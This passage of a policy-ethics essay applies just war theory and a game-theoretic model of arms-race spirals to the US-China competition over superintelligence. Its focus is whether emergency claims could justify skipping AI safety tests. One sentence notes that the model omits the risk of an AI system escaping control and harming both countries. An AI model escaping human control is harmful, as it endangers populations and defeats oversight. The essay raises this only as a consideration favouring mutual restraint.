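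A Chinese official could accept all of this and still regard an American monopoly as a mortal danger. Elections correct mistakes that hurt voters, and Chinese citizens don't vote in American elections. Walzer writes that genuine democracies have not committed mass murder against their own citizens, but adds that their record abroad is less satisfactory. China remembers Eisenhower's atomic threats. If Washington could disarm China whenever it liked, China's independence would depend on the intentions of each new American president.

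The argument about obedient robots also applies to an elected president who commands them, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks anyone would find it hard to resist using such power. A democracy is a safer owner of superintelligence only if it remains a democracy after acquiring it.

By Rawls's reasoning, a democracy cannot claim the emergency exception merely because it is fighting a worse government. Japan in 1945 was an outlaw state and the United States was a democracy, yet he says the exception never applied to the United States at any time in that war. He considered Nazism peculiarly evil because Hitler saw no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies, only of ruling them by terror. The Chinese government is repressive, but the United States trades with it and has discussed AI guardrails with it.

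Rawls also holds that the civilians of an outlaw state are not responsible for what their leaders do and keep their human rights. Even if China's government has no valid emergency claim, the Chinese civilians whose lives an American laboratory puts at risk have done nothing to forfeit those rights.

Some critics think Rawls should not have accepted the exception at all. *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* (2024) objects that the exception lets governments use innocent people merely as means, which conflicts with the Kantian side of his theory of justice. The paper calls the result "emergency terrorism". The objection concerns deliberate attacks on civilians, so it applies less directly to a laboratory that skips a test.

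But a government's record may justify milder measures. In his 2006 preface, Walzer notes that nobody proposed a war against France over its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq seemed dangerous because of the character of Saddam Hussein's government. Walzer doesn't think brutality alone justifies a war, but he thinks other states may use limited force to contain a brutal government that has attacked or massacred people and might do so again. They contained Iraq this way between 1991 and 2003, with an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. Walzer wants many states to share such work, because a state that does it alone may be tempted by a quicker solution. By similar reasoning, China's record could support chip controls that many countries enforce together, but it would not support exposing those countries to an untested system.

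### Which country is behind

The trailing country has the stronger claim if claims are judged by how imminent the danger is. While American models lead, the danger to China is closer because the United States is more likely to gain any decisive strategic advantage first. China would also remain exposed if it waited, while the United States has more room to be careful and might still be ahead after running a six-month test.

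Americans can reply that their lead may not last. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could catch up by stealing algorithms and building faster, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. A country that expects its rival to overtake it next year has the same fear as a country that is already behind. If the permission belonged to whichever country was behind, it would pass to the other country whenever the lead changed, and a government could claim it by being pessimistic about its own program.

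Being behind increases the danger, but it can also make breaking the rules less useful. Rawls would allow the bombing of cities only if Britain was sure it would do substantial good, not for a doubtful marginal gain. Suppose China is twelve months behind and skips the six-month test. It is still six months behind, and it has added to a risk that everyone bears. If it is three months behind, skipping the test puts it three months ahead, and the United States can then claim to be the country in danger.

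A country that is far behind would gain more from sabotage, which slows the leader directly. So the trailing country's advantage in the argument is greatest when it would most want to justify sabotage, the act most likely to start a war.

### Who created the danger

Someone who starts a fight has a weak claim to self-defense when the other person hits back, and China could make a similar argument about AI. American companies openly set out to build superintelligence, and Washington announced that it wanted global dominance in AI. If China responded with a crash program and the United States then claimed an emergency, the United States would be citing a danger it had helped provoke, much as Walzer thinks it did at Hiroshima.

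But the two governments would disagree about when the contest began. An American could date it to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, or to Chinese hacking of American companies years earlier. A Chinese official could date it to the chip controls of 2022. It is also unclear whether research counts as a provocation. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a state that grows stronger by governing itself well wrongs nobody, even if its neighbors fear it. Training a better model is at least somewhat like growing stronger in this way.

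A fairer standard would be which country first did something wrong, such as skipping a safety test on a dangerous system or wrecking the other's data centers. Neither government has the better claim by this standard until someone shows that the other did something like this, and a skipped test is easy to hide.

Even a government that clearly moved first would keep some of its claim. Rawls writes that responsibility for a war rarely falls on only one side, although "some hands are dirtier than others". He thinks a people with somewhat dirty hands may still have a right, and even a duty, to defend itself. Most of the people a conqueror would rule had no say in whether their government moved first.

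Vattel thought a wrongdoer could put itself back in the right. The Samnites, a people of ancient Italy, ravaged the lands of Rome's allies and later offered full reparation, but the Romans refused and insisted on war. In Vattel's view, that refusal put the Samnites in the right. Similarly, a government that had started an AI race could improve its position by offering fair terms for ending it, and its rival would weaken its own position by rejecting them.

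### What each would do with a lead

Vattel held that a state's power threatens others only when the state also has the will to use it. But states can't read one another's minds, so he let them act on probabilities. He wrote that a man who meets a stranger in a forest pointing a musket at him need not wait to learn whether the stranger means to fire. In Vattel's view, the right to act against a danger grows with both its probability and its size, and a state that has already shown itself unjust or ambitious gives its neighbors reason to act sooner. Two countries with the same technology could therefore pose very different dangers.

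Americans have some evidence for their claim. China refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force, and a Chinese military lead would make that easier. But even Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly with superintelligence.

American talk of dominance counts against the United States. Rawls says a liberal society becomes an outlaw state if it makes its citizens fight to win power and empire. He also expects a just people's actions and statements during a conflict to show what kind of peace it wants. A government that wants credit for good intentions could say in advance what it would not do with a lead in AI, and let others check.

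Vattel's rule works badly for a harm as large as the loss of a country's independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that American analysts see a 50 percent chance that China would use a lead to dominate the United States, and Chinese analysts see a 5 percent chance of the reverse. The American estimate is ten times higher, but few governments would ignore a 5 percent chance of subjugation. Even if the two countries' intentions really differ, both may be alarmed enough to act.

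Guesses about intentions also go wrong. Around 1700, several European powers feared France so much that they tried to keep a French prince off the Spanish throne. He took it anyway, and Vattel conceded that later events had shown those powers to be too suspicious. Intentions change too, so a rival has to think about whoever will control the lead next. The United States can elect a new president every four years, and the Manhattan Project continued after the fear of Germany that started it had passed.

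The United States has the better case on the character of the two governments. China has the better case on present danger, at least while it trails in AI, and a plausible case on who provoked whom. There is no agreed way to weigh a free press and fair elections against being six months behind, so the verdict depends largely on who is judging.

### Who may judge?

Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian, addressed this problem in a 1539 lecture on the law of war, a few years after Spain began its conquest of Peru. In *The Second Relectio*, he argues that a ruler's belief that his cause is just does not prove that it is. Rulers nearly always believe their cause is just, so if belief were enough, most wars would be just on both sides, everyone fighting in them would be innocent, and nobody could lawfully kill anyone.

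Vitoria therefore requires a ruler to examine the case for war with great care and listen to people who oppose it. The ruler should consult many wise and upright people, rather than rely on his own judgment or that of a few advisers. A small group of officials studying secret reports about a foreign laboratory would not meet that standard.

Vitoria thinks a war can't be just on both sides unless somebody is mistaken. One side may be in the right while the other fights in good faith out of "invincible ignorance", an error that honest inquiry would not have corrected. The mistaken side's war is still unjust, but its leaders are not guilty. Leaders who could have learned the truth but didn't try have no such excuse.

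Vattel agreed that the two sides can't both be right. But he thought no state had the authority to decide which one was, because sovereign states are equals and none may judge another. If states tried to judge each other, each would claim all the rights of war for itself and treat its enemy as a robber. The fighting would become crueler and harder to end, and it would draw in neutral countries.

Vattel concluded that states should treat a regular war as just on both sides in their outward dealings, and allow each side whatever they allow the other. This protects the unjust side from punishment but does not make its cause just. He compared that side's leaders to a debtor who avoids paying because the legal deadline for claiming the debt has passed, but who has still failed in his duty.

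Vattel allows both sides the ordinary means of war and denies both anything that is unlawful in itself, so his argument doesn't support giving both countries the emergency permission. In the same way, other countries could insist that the United States and China both run the six-month test, without first deciding whose fears are better founded.

The older writers' claim that only one side can be right also fits AI poorly. They were thinking largely of disputes over rights and property. If Burgundy belongs to the King of France, it can't also belong to the emperor. But each country's AI program can endanger the other country at the same time. Vitoria's advice for doubtful cases is more useful here, since nobody owns superintelligence yet. He says that if a province has no lawful owner and two kings have equally good claims to it, a king whose rival offers to divide it must accept, even if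 he is strong enough to seize it all.

### The sliding scale

An official might admit that both countries face some danger and still argue that the one with the better cause is entitled to do more to protect itself. Walzer calls this idea the sliding scale and sums it up as "the more justice, the more right". He finds a hint of it in an earlier work by Rawls, who wrote that a country whose right to fight is doubtful must accept tighter limits on how it fights.

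Walzer welcomes this if it only means that a country with a doubtful cause should be especially scrupulous. He objects when people use it to give a country with an excellent cause extra license. Soldiers who merely believe their cause is just will take the same license, and will justify what they did to themselves and their comrades. Exceptions would gradually weaken the rules. In the scale's extreme form, the just side may do anything useful, and the enemy is to blame for all the suffering.

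Walzer illustrates the alternative with a Chinese story. In 638 BC the Duke of Sung refused to attack an enemy army until it had crossed a river and formed its ranks, and he lost the battle. Mao, lecturing on guerrilla war in 1938, mocked the duke's "asinine ethics". Walzer replies that we should all behave like the duke until the very last minute. He would let leaders break the rules only when catastrophe is imminent. He expects this single high threshold to restrain leaders better than a sliding scale, because they have to resist pressure for a long time before they reach it.

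An American who argues from democracy alone is using the sliding scale, because she infers from the justice of her country's cause that it may do what others may not. Walzer's threshold blocks that inference but doesn't remove the problem he identified, since leaders who are sure they are just will also find it easier to believe that catastrophe is near. The nature of the enemy also helps determine what counts as a catastrophe, as it does in Walzer's own example of a war against Hitler. The reading of Rawls that Walzer accepts is safer, because it demands more restraint from the country with the weaker case and gives the other no extra freedom, but it works only if some government admits that its case is weak.

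### Can both sides be justified?

Philosophers distinguish a justified act, which the agent had good enough moral reason to do, from an excused one, which was wrong but for which the agent isn't to blame. If American sabotage of a Chinese data center would be justified, China may have no right to prevent it, but if it would only be excused, China is entitled to resist and other countries are entitled to help.

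Jeff McMahan tests this with an imaginary case in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*. Five airmen in a just humanitarian war are about to bomb a military target, which is the only way to save 100 civilians. The explosion will also throw debris onto a village in a neutral country and kill its five inhabitants. Everyone involved knows these facts. McMahan asks whether the villagers, who have an anti-aircraft weapon, may shoot down the plane.

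Most people McMahan has discussed the case with think the villagers are permitted to fire. If they are right, the airmen may bomb because they prevent a much greater loss, and the villagers may fire because they are defending their own lives. McMahan once defended this answer but now distrusts it. If the villagers fired, they would kill five people to save five, and the 100 civilians would die as well. He now leans toward thinking that the villagers are not permitted to fire, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument.

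His example involving states is the Winter War of 1939–40. The Soviet Union wanted some Finnish territory to better defend Leningrad against Germany. It offered a larger area in exchange, Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. As McMahan notes, more than a million civilians later died in the German siege of the city, so the Soviet fear was well founded. Yet nearly everyone outside the Soviet Union thought Finland was right to fight back.

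The example doesn't fully fit McMahan's argument, because the Soviet Union also set up a puppet Finnish government, which suggests it wanted more than a buffer. The invasion also helped create part of the danger it was supposed to reduce. Finland joined the German attack in 1941, and Finnish troops held the northern side of the siege of Leningrad.

Whether both sides can be justified depends partly on the kind of emergency they claim. Rawls's version concerns the whole world. If humanity would be better off with an American victory in the AI race, it can't also be better off with a Chinese one, so at most one government can be right. Walzer's version relies on a leader's special duty to his own people. Two leaders can have that duty at once, so someone who accepts this version has more reason to think both sides could be justified.

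But the freedom to put oneself first has limits. McMahan says that a person under attack may not save himself with a grenade that would also kill two innocent bystanders. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and a government that skips the test puts all of them at risk. The comparison isn't exact, because their deaths aren't certain, but even a 1 percent chance of killing six billion people amounts to 60 million deaths on average. This objection applies to both countries, however good or bad their governments are.

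Honest mistakes make emergency claims harder to judge. A woman who knows that a killer is nearby might reasonably shoot the man at her door, then learn that he was the killer's innocent twin. Her evidence justified shooting him even though the facts didn't. Two governments that act on careful but false intelligence reports could be in the same position. Vitoria would call such leaders excused rather than just. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan, as McMahan describes her view, holds that a person may justifiably use defensive force only against someone who really is culpable, and that force against an innocent person is at most excused. If both governments are racing out of honest and reasonable fear, neither is culpable for doing so, and on her view neither would be justified in attacking the other.

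### The better case and the better rule

One country may have the better claim, even if its rival will never admit it. Rawls rejects the idea that because everyone is guilty of something, nobody may blame anyone. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, gives the example of Kurdish fighters trying to rescue Yazidis from genocide by the Islamic State. It's hard to believe the two sides had equal rights to kill each other, and some recent philosophers, led by McMahan, argue that only the just side may kill in war.

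Similarly, if China intended to enslave Americans and had nothing to fear from them, the American claim would be better, and people in other countries would have reason to act on that judgment. Vattel left other countries free to decide which side seemed to be in the right and to help it. Allies have to make this kind of judgment when they decide whether to join chip controls, and engineers have to make it when they decide whether to work on a crash program.

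A rule that lets only the country with the better case set aside moral limits would be a mistake, however. Both governments could endorse it, each thinking it restrained only the other. Lazar notes that soldiers almost always believe they are fighting for just aims, so those on the unjust side would ignore any limits meant for them alone. He thinks this is reason enough in practice to hold both sides to the same rules. Under a one-sided rule, an American president could skip the safety test with a clear conscience, and China would run its own only if its leaders agreed that their cause was worse.

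## How can two sincere emergency claims drive a race?

If each government judges its own case, each must also guess what the other will do with the same freedom. That can lead to distrust, which Thomas Hobbes called "diffidence" and listed among the causes of conflict in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that a man who distrusts his neighbors has no protection "so reasonable as anticipation", which means mastering other people before they can master him. Hobbes thought that survival required this and that people generally allowed it, in effect giving everyone permission to act first in an emergency.

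He also explained why peaceful people would use it. A few people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be content "within modest bounds", but they couldn't survive for long by defense alone, so they must seek more power too. The result is a fear spiral, in which each side races because it thinks the other may, even if both would prefer that neither did.

### Why defense looks like attack

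The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. What one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

AI makes it hard to tell what a rival is preparing to do, and it may also favor attackers. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into foreign networks. A satellite photograph of a new data center doesn't show whether the engineers inside are designing medicines or weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also cite analysts who fear that AI will help attackers more than defenders, for instance by letting them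 invent new biological weapons.

States can also misjudge how they look from abroad. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes a 1999 report on India and Pakistan. According to the report, Indians often said that Pakistan understood they had no hostile designs on it, while many Pakistanis feared that a major Indian attack could threaten their nation's survival. Americans who think of AI dominance as protection for the free world may likewise be wrong to assume that China knows they mean it no harm.

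In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the most dangerous form of the problem, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and each further guess gives him another reason to fire first.

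### A model of the spiral

Baliga and Sjöström show that leaders can end up in a spiral even when they understand it perfectly. Jervis had thought that spirals happen partly because leaders "do not understand" them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how strong its own financial, moral and political reasons against building are, but not how strong the other's are. A few possible governments have such weak reasons that they would build whatever the other did. The rest would prefer that neither built, but would build if they were sure the other would.

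The figures for the six-month safety test produced a prisoner's dilemma, in which abandoning the limits made each country safer whatever the other did. In this model, by contrast, most governments have nothing to gain by racing against a rival that holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. Cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but under some conditions both governments are still certain to race.

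The figures in this example are invented. Let c be the amount a government loses by racing to superintelligence. It is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the government itself knows it. A government that races alone gains 0.05 minus c. One that holds back while its rival races loses 1.2. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses its own c. If neither races, neither gains or loses anything.

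Let p be the chance that the rival races. The expected payoff is 0.05 × (1 − p) − c for racing and −1.2 × p for holding back, so racing is better if c is below 0.05 + 1.15p.

Suppose a government starts by assuming that its rival will hold back, so p is 0. It races only if its cost is below 0.05, which has a 5 percent chance. The rival can work this out. Facing a 5 percent chance of being left behind, it races if its own cost is below 0.1075, which has a 10.75 percent chance. Allowing for that raises the first government's chance of racing to 17.4 percent. Repeating the reasoning raises the chance to 25, 33.7, 43.8, 55.3, 68.6 and 83.9 percent. At the ninth step after the initial 5 percent, it reaches 100 percent, and both governments race whatever their costs.

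In about nine cases out of ten, neither government would have wanted to race if the other had held back. Each now loses 0.5 on average and gains no lead. Even the rare government that would always race would have done better if neither had raced.

The spiral continues only if each increase in risk leads more governments to race. Suppose 5 percent of possible governments had costs below 0.05 and all the others had costs above 0.2. A 5 percent risk would lead only governments with costs below 0.1075 to race. No additional governments fall in that range, so the spiral would stop at once. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition ensures that there are no such gaps. It requires that, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs no higher than c, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, is at least c. In the earlier example, this product is 1.2 times c, so the condition holds.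 It tends to hold when governments know little about each other. If each knew the other's cost fairly precisely, and neither cost was very low, mutual restraint would be possible again.

### What a moral limit changes

Now suppose that racing means breaking a moral limit, such as the rule against skipping the safety test, and that breaking it lowers a racer's payoff by a further 0.1. This penalty might come from guilt, engineers' resignations or the loss of allies. A government then races only if c is below 1.15p − 0.05. If it expects its rival to hold back, it never races, because even if c were zero, it would lose 0.1 to gain 0.05. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would change its choice if it expected the other to keep to its own.

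Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium. The tipping point between the two equilibria is p = 1/3, where p is the chance each government assigns to the other racing. If both start at 30 percent, the next steps give 29.5 and 28.9 percent, and the figure falls to zero. If they start at 40 percent, the next steps give 41 and 42.2 percent, and the figure climbs to 100.

| Rule | Chance of racing against a rival sure to hold back | Where the spiral leads |
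|---|---|---|
| No moral limit | 5% | Both race |
| The limit binds both | 0 | Both hold back if p starts below 1/3, and both race if it starts above |
| An emergency exempts both | 5% | Both race |
| An emergency exempts one | 5% for the exempt side, 0 for the other | Both race |
| A state is exempt only if its rival races | 0 | Both hold back if p starts below 1/5, and both race if it starts above |
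| No moral limit, and being left behind loses only 0.7 | 5% | Each side's chance of racing settles near 14% |

The limit works because it stops the few governments that would otherwise race first. Most of the others hold back only because they no longer fear those few. Any limit that lowers a racer's payoff by more than 0.05 has this effect, though a weaker limit leaves a lower tipping point. If an emergency exempts both sides, the 5 percent that would race first are again free to do so, and mutual racing is the only outcome left.

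Exempting only one side has the same result. Suppose only the United States is exempt, because it has the better cause, and China accepts this and considers itself bound by the limit. If the United States starts with a 5 percent chance of racing, China has a 0.75 percent chance of racing despite the limit, which raises the American figure to 5.9 percent and the Chinese figure to 1.7 percent. The spiral takes longer but still ends in a race. Exempting only the better government therefore fails here, even if both countries agree on which government that is.

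The narrower principle from the discussion of Kant does better. It lets a state set aside a limit only if its rival has done so, which means a state that races loses the extra 0.1 only if its rival turns out to have held back. Restraint is still possible, but the tipping point falls from one third to one fifth. Even a careful exception makes restraint more fragile, because a frightened government no longer has to consider a moral penalty for racing when its rival is racing too.

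The size of the loss from being left behind matters as much as the moral limit. If that loss is 0.7 instead of 1.2, each side's chance of racing rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent and no further, even with no moral limit, because a government whose cost of racing is above 0.7 would rather be left behind. Baliga and Sjöström's model excludes this case by assuming that even the most reluctant government would race if it were sure its rival would. This assumption holds for AI only if both governments believe that coming second would be a disaster, which Chinese leaders have not said in public.

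### What the example leaves out

Each government in the example chooses once, without seeing what its rival does. Real governments can skip one test, watch for a response and change course. Choosing repeatedly could calm them if they can see each other's restraint, or alarm them if they can see only the racing.

In the example, officials must also think through nine rounds of guesses. In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which people won a prize by guessing a number close to two thirds of the group's average guess. Most reasoned only one or two steps ahead. Officials who stopped that early would put the chance of a race at 11 to 17 percent. But a government does not need to imagine the later steps if it can watch its rival take them, so the spiral could develop over several years without much foresight by either government.

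Another assumption is that both sides feel the moral cost and that each knows the other feels it. A moral limit on one side eases the other's fear only if the other can see it working. If Americans believe that Chinese leaders would skip a safety test without remorse, they will treat China as already exempt from that limit, and the race will escalate.

Baliga and Sjöström admit that they simplify by treating a nation as one person with settled preferences. They suggest that extremists might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming. An intelligence agency or a company could do something similar with an alarming briefing. The example also leaves out the risk that an AI system escapes control and harms both countries, which can favor mutual restraint.

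### Can talk stop a fear spiral?

Without a court to enforce it, an arms treaty is only a promise. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, every government wants its rival to disarm, so even governments that plan to race have a reason to sound peaceful. The model nevertheless has an equilibrium in which talk makes a race less likely.

Before choosing whether to race, each government sends either a peaceful or an aggressive message. The peaceful message comes sincerely from governments that find racing most burdensome, and deceptively from those that find it least burdensome and want to race alone. The governments in between care most about matching what the rival does, so they send the aggressive message. If both messages are aggressive, each government knows that the other is tough but open to restraint, and neither races. If one is aggressive and the other peaceful, both race. If both are peaceful,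 the sincere governments hold back and take the risk that the other is lying.

With the figures in the example and no moral limit, this arrangement lets both sides hold back about 43 percent of the time. Both race about 30 percent of the time, and one races alone in the remaining 27 percent. Without talk, both always race. With talk, the chance of a race approaches zero as governments that would race regardless become rarer. But talk can fail even then, because nothing compels either side to believe the messages.

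Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each kind of message. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a pause in building battleships, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it.

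The model is a reason not to read too much into official language about AI. A treasury secretary who says that nothing else would matter if China won might still accept a bargain. A foreign ministry that dismisses talk of danger as fearmongering might be sincere, or it might be hiding a program. Talk also helps much less if moving first is very valuable, because the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and many people who make emergency claims about superintelligence believe that moving first is that valuable.

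### How a rivalry becomes an emergency

A government has to persuade people before it can set limits aside. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside normal politics. Someone with standing, such as a president or a general, names something that is in danger and says ordinary procedures are too slow to save it. The attempt succeeds only if an audience agrees.

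The theory describes how such claims work, but not whether the danger is real. A true warning and a false one can win the same powers. A successful claim can remove the moral cost of 0.1 in the example and raise the loss that people expect from coming second. It also gives the rival reason to expect a race.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this pattern in American debates about AI rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could, so governments should win first and write the rules later. In 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google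 asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri thinks this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

Lawmakers have not always accepted competition with China as a reason to give up limits on AI companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

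Abiri sees a similar process in Beijing but concedes that the evidence is more circumstantial, because the party deliberates in private. His best example is China's July 2023 rules for generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept censorship rules, security assessments and the duty to register algorithms. This made it easier for companies to develop AI while China kept political control over what it produces. Abiri writes that party leaders present AI as a contest for national survival, but in the speeches he quotes, they talk about commanding heights, core technologies and unprecedented risks. That language shows strong competition. A wish to help Chinese companies grow would explain the looser rules equally well.

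### One side's precaution, the other side's evidence

Each government's measures give the other new reasons for alarm. Abiri reports that in March 2025 OpenAI asked Washington for lighter rules and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is the target date in China's 2017 AI plan, which Chinese officials could describe as economic development but which Americans came to treat as evidence of a threat.

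American chip controls had a similar effect in China. In July 2023, nine months after Washington restricted advanced chips, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that "a certain developed country" sought technological hegemony and maliciously obstructed other countries' development. He also warned against using AI to seek military hegemony. According to Abiri, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, found ways to use foreign ones through cloud services, and sped up their own research. Abiri, who opposes the race, describes Xi's April 2025 speech on self-reliance in AI as "battlefield rhetoric". An American official who favors the race could easily read the same speech as proof of hostile intent.

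This can happen without either side lying. A country that has lost its chip supply has good reason to make its own chips, and its rival has good reason to worry when those chips are for an advanced AI industry.

Secrecy and emergency powers would leave each country with worse evidence about the other's AI work. If Washington classified its leading AI projects to protect them from theft, Chinese analysts would lose much of what they now learn from public releases. They might assume the worst about what they could no longer see. If China then closed its own laboratories to outsiders, Americans could cite that as proof of the crash program they had feared.

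### Do threat claims raise support for racing?

The most direct test would be to tell some people about a rival's AI program, tell others nothing, and compare how willing each group is to drop safety rules. A search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though several studies come close.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) randomly assigned Americans to different messages about an AI arms race. One message, attributed to a national security official, urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk's warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war. A third added Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity to the same warning. Participants then rated two statements, one supporting more military spending on AI and one supporting cooperation with China. The call to stay ahead of China barely changed either rating. Musk's warning reduced support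 for military spending by 27 percent, though GovAI does not explain what the percentage measures.

This is weak evidence against the idea that threat claims build support for a race. The study tested three messages on two questions, so one clear effect out of six could be partly luck. Hawking's similar warning had no comparable effect. All participants, including those who saw no news article, read that an arms race was beginning, so the study did not test the effect of being told about one. It also predates ChatGPT, and few Americans had thought much about the subject then.

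A randomized experiment in China found a clearer effect on a different question, data privacy. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that internet users were more willing to share personal data with private companies after being reminded of AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Privacy is a much smaller matter than the safety of a dangerous AI system, but the result fits the theory of securitization because reminders of a foreign rival made people more willing to give up a protection.

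*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, an experiment about the threat from China in general, found that messages about the threat shifted Democrats' and Republicans' foreign policy preferences in parallel, whoever delivered them. The messages did not reduce the parties' dislike of each other. A warning about China may therefore move both parties' voters on policy, though the experiment did not cover AI.

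Public support for American leadership in AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 percent considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports broad support for American leadership. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when an April 2026 poll made voters choose, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead.

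*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The link between perceived risk and support for safety rules is a correlation, so it doesn't show how a new warning about a rival would affect opinion. But it suggests that talk of AI's dangers could push opinion the opposite way from talk of China's progress.

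In a crisis, however, officials would make the decision rather than voters. War games put people with relevant experience in the position of officials who have just received bad news. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise about advising the American president. Participants learned that China had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. Later in the exercise, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

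Participants gave opposite advice in response to the same news. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who expected AGI to give the first country a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, as securitization theory predicts. But players held their beliefs before the exercise began, and there was no comparison group that heard about a smaller Chinese program. The after-action report also gives no counts, so it can't show how many players the threat influenced, or how much.

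Players in another game, Intelligence Rising, have gone further. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman cite an earlier study of the game, which found that teams falling behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

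These sessions show how a spiral could unfold and which choices intelligent people find tempting under pressure, but they are poor evidence of how likely a spiral is. The designers write the rules, the moderator sets the odds, and the players won't have to live through the war. People who come to play a game about an AI race may also assume that they are supposed to race.

### Would the race happen anyway?

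American companies were competing fiercely before officials began to speak of survival. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for their search business. Companies also compete for researchers, customers and investors, and a company that waits six months for a safety test may lose all three to a rival in San Francisco. Prestige is another motive. Baliga and Sjöström include the pleasure of leading a nuclear state among a leader's possible private reasons to arm, and an AI executive or a head of state can want to be first for the same reason.

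The example can represent these motives as a larger gain from racing alone. If the gain is 0.3 instead of 0.05, at least a fifth of possible governments will race even if they are sure their rival won't, and even with the moral limit in place. The spiral then leads all the others to race too. A modest moral limit stops a race driven mostly by fear, but it is too weak to stop one driven by a large gain. Abolishing the emergency permission would accomplish little if governments are racing mainly for that gain.

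On this view, companies talk about China mainly because it helps them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who said it was an open secret in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. According to the article, some people who promote the idea of a race believe it, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that a race to AGI has begun, note that OpenAI has used the contest with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material.

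Appeals to competition with China are older than the current argument about AI. Abiri reports that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about an AGI arms race justify very large investments, such as the $500 billion Stargate data center project, and help companies shape the rules that govern them.

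Commercial motives explain the speed of AI development and much of the lobbying well, but they explain government actions less well. Chip controls cost American companies sales, and Nvidia lobbied against them. No company can lawfully bomb a foreign data center, and few would want to. Companies also need a reason that the public will accept. A legislature might waive a safety law to avoid losing to China, but not to help companies earn more.

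The two explanations often work together. In 2018 Google pledged not to use AI for weapons. In early 2025 it dropped the pledge, and its leaders wrote that democracies should lead a global competition in AI. Abiri sees this as part of the company's turn toward national security. Google may have wanted military contracts, and its leaders may also have believed what they wrote. Either way, the rivalry with China gave them a respectable reason to abandon a moral limit they had set themselves.

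Another objection is that weakness is more dangerous than fear. During the Cold War, some argued that wars come from mutual distrust, so the United States should reassure the Soviet Union. Others blamed wars on a failure to deter aggressors and recommended toughness. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they cannot settle this dispute, because their model assumes that distrust is the problem. If China's government would race no matter what the United States did, American restraint would only let China get ahead.

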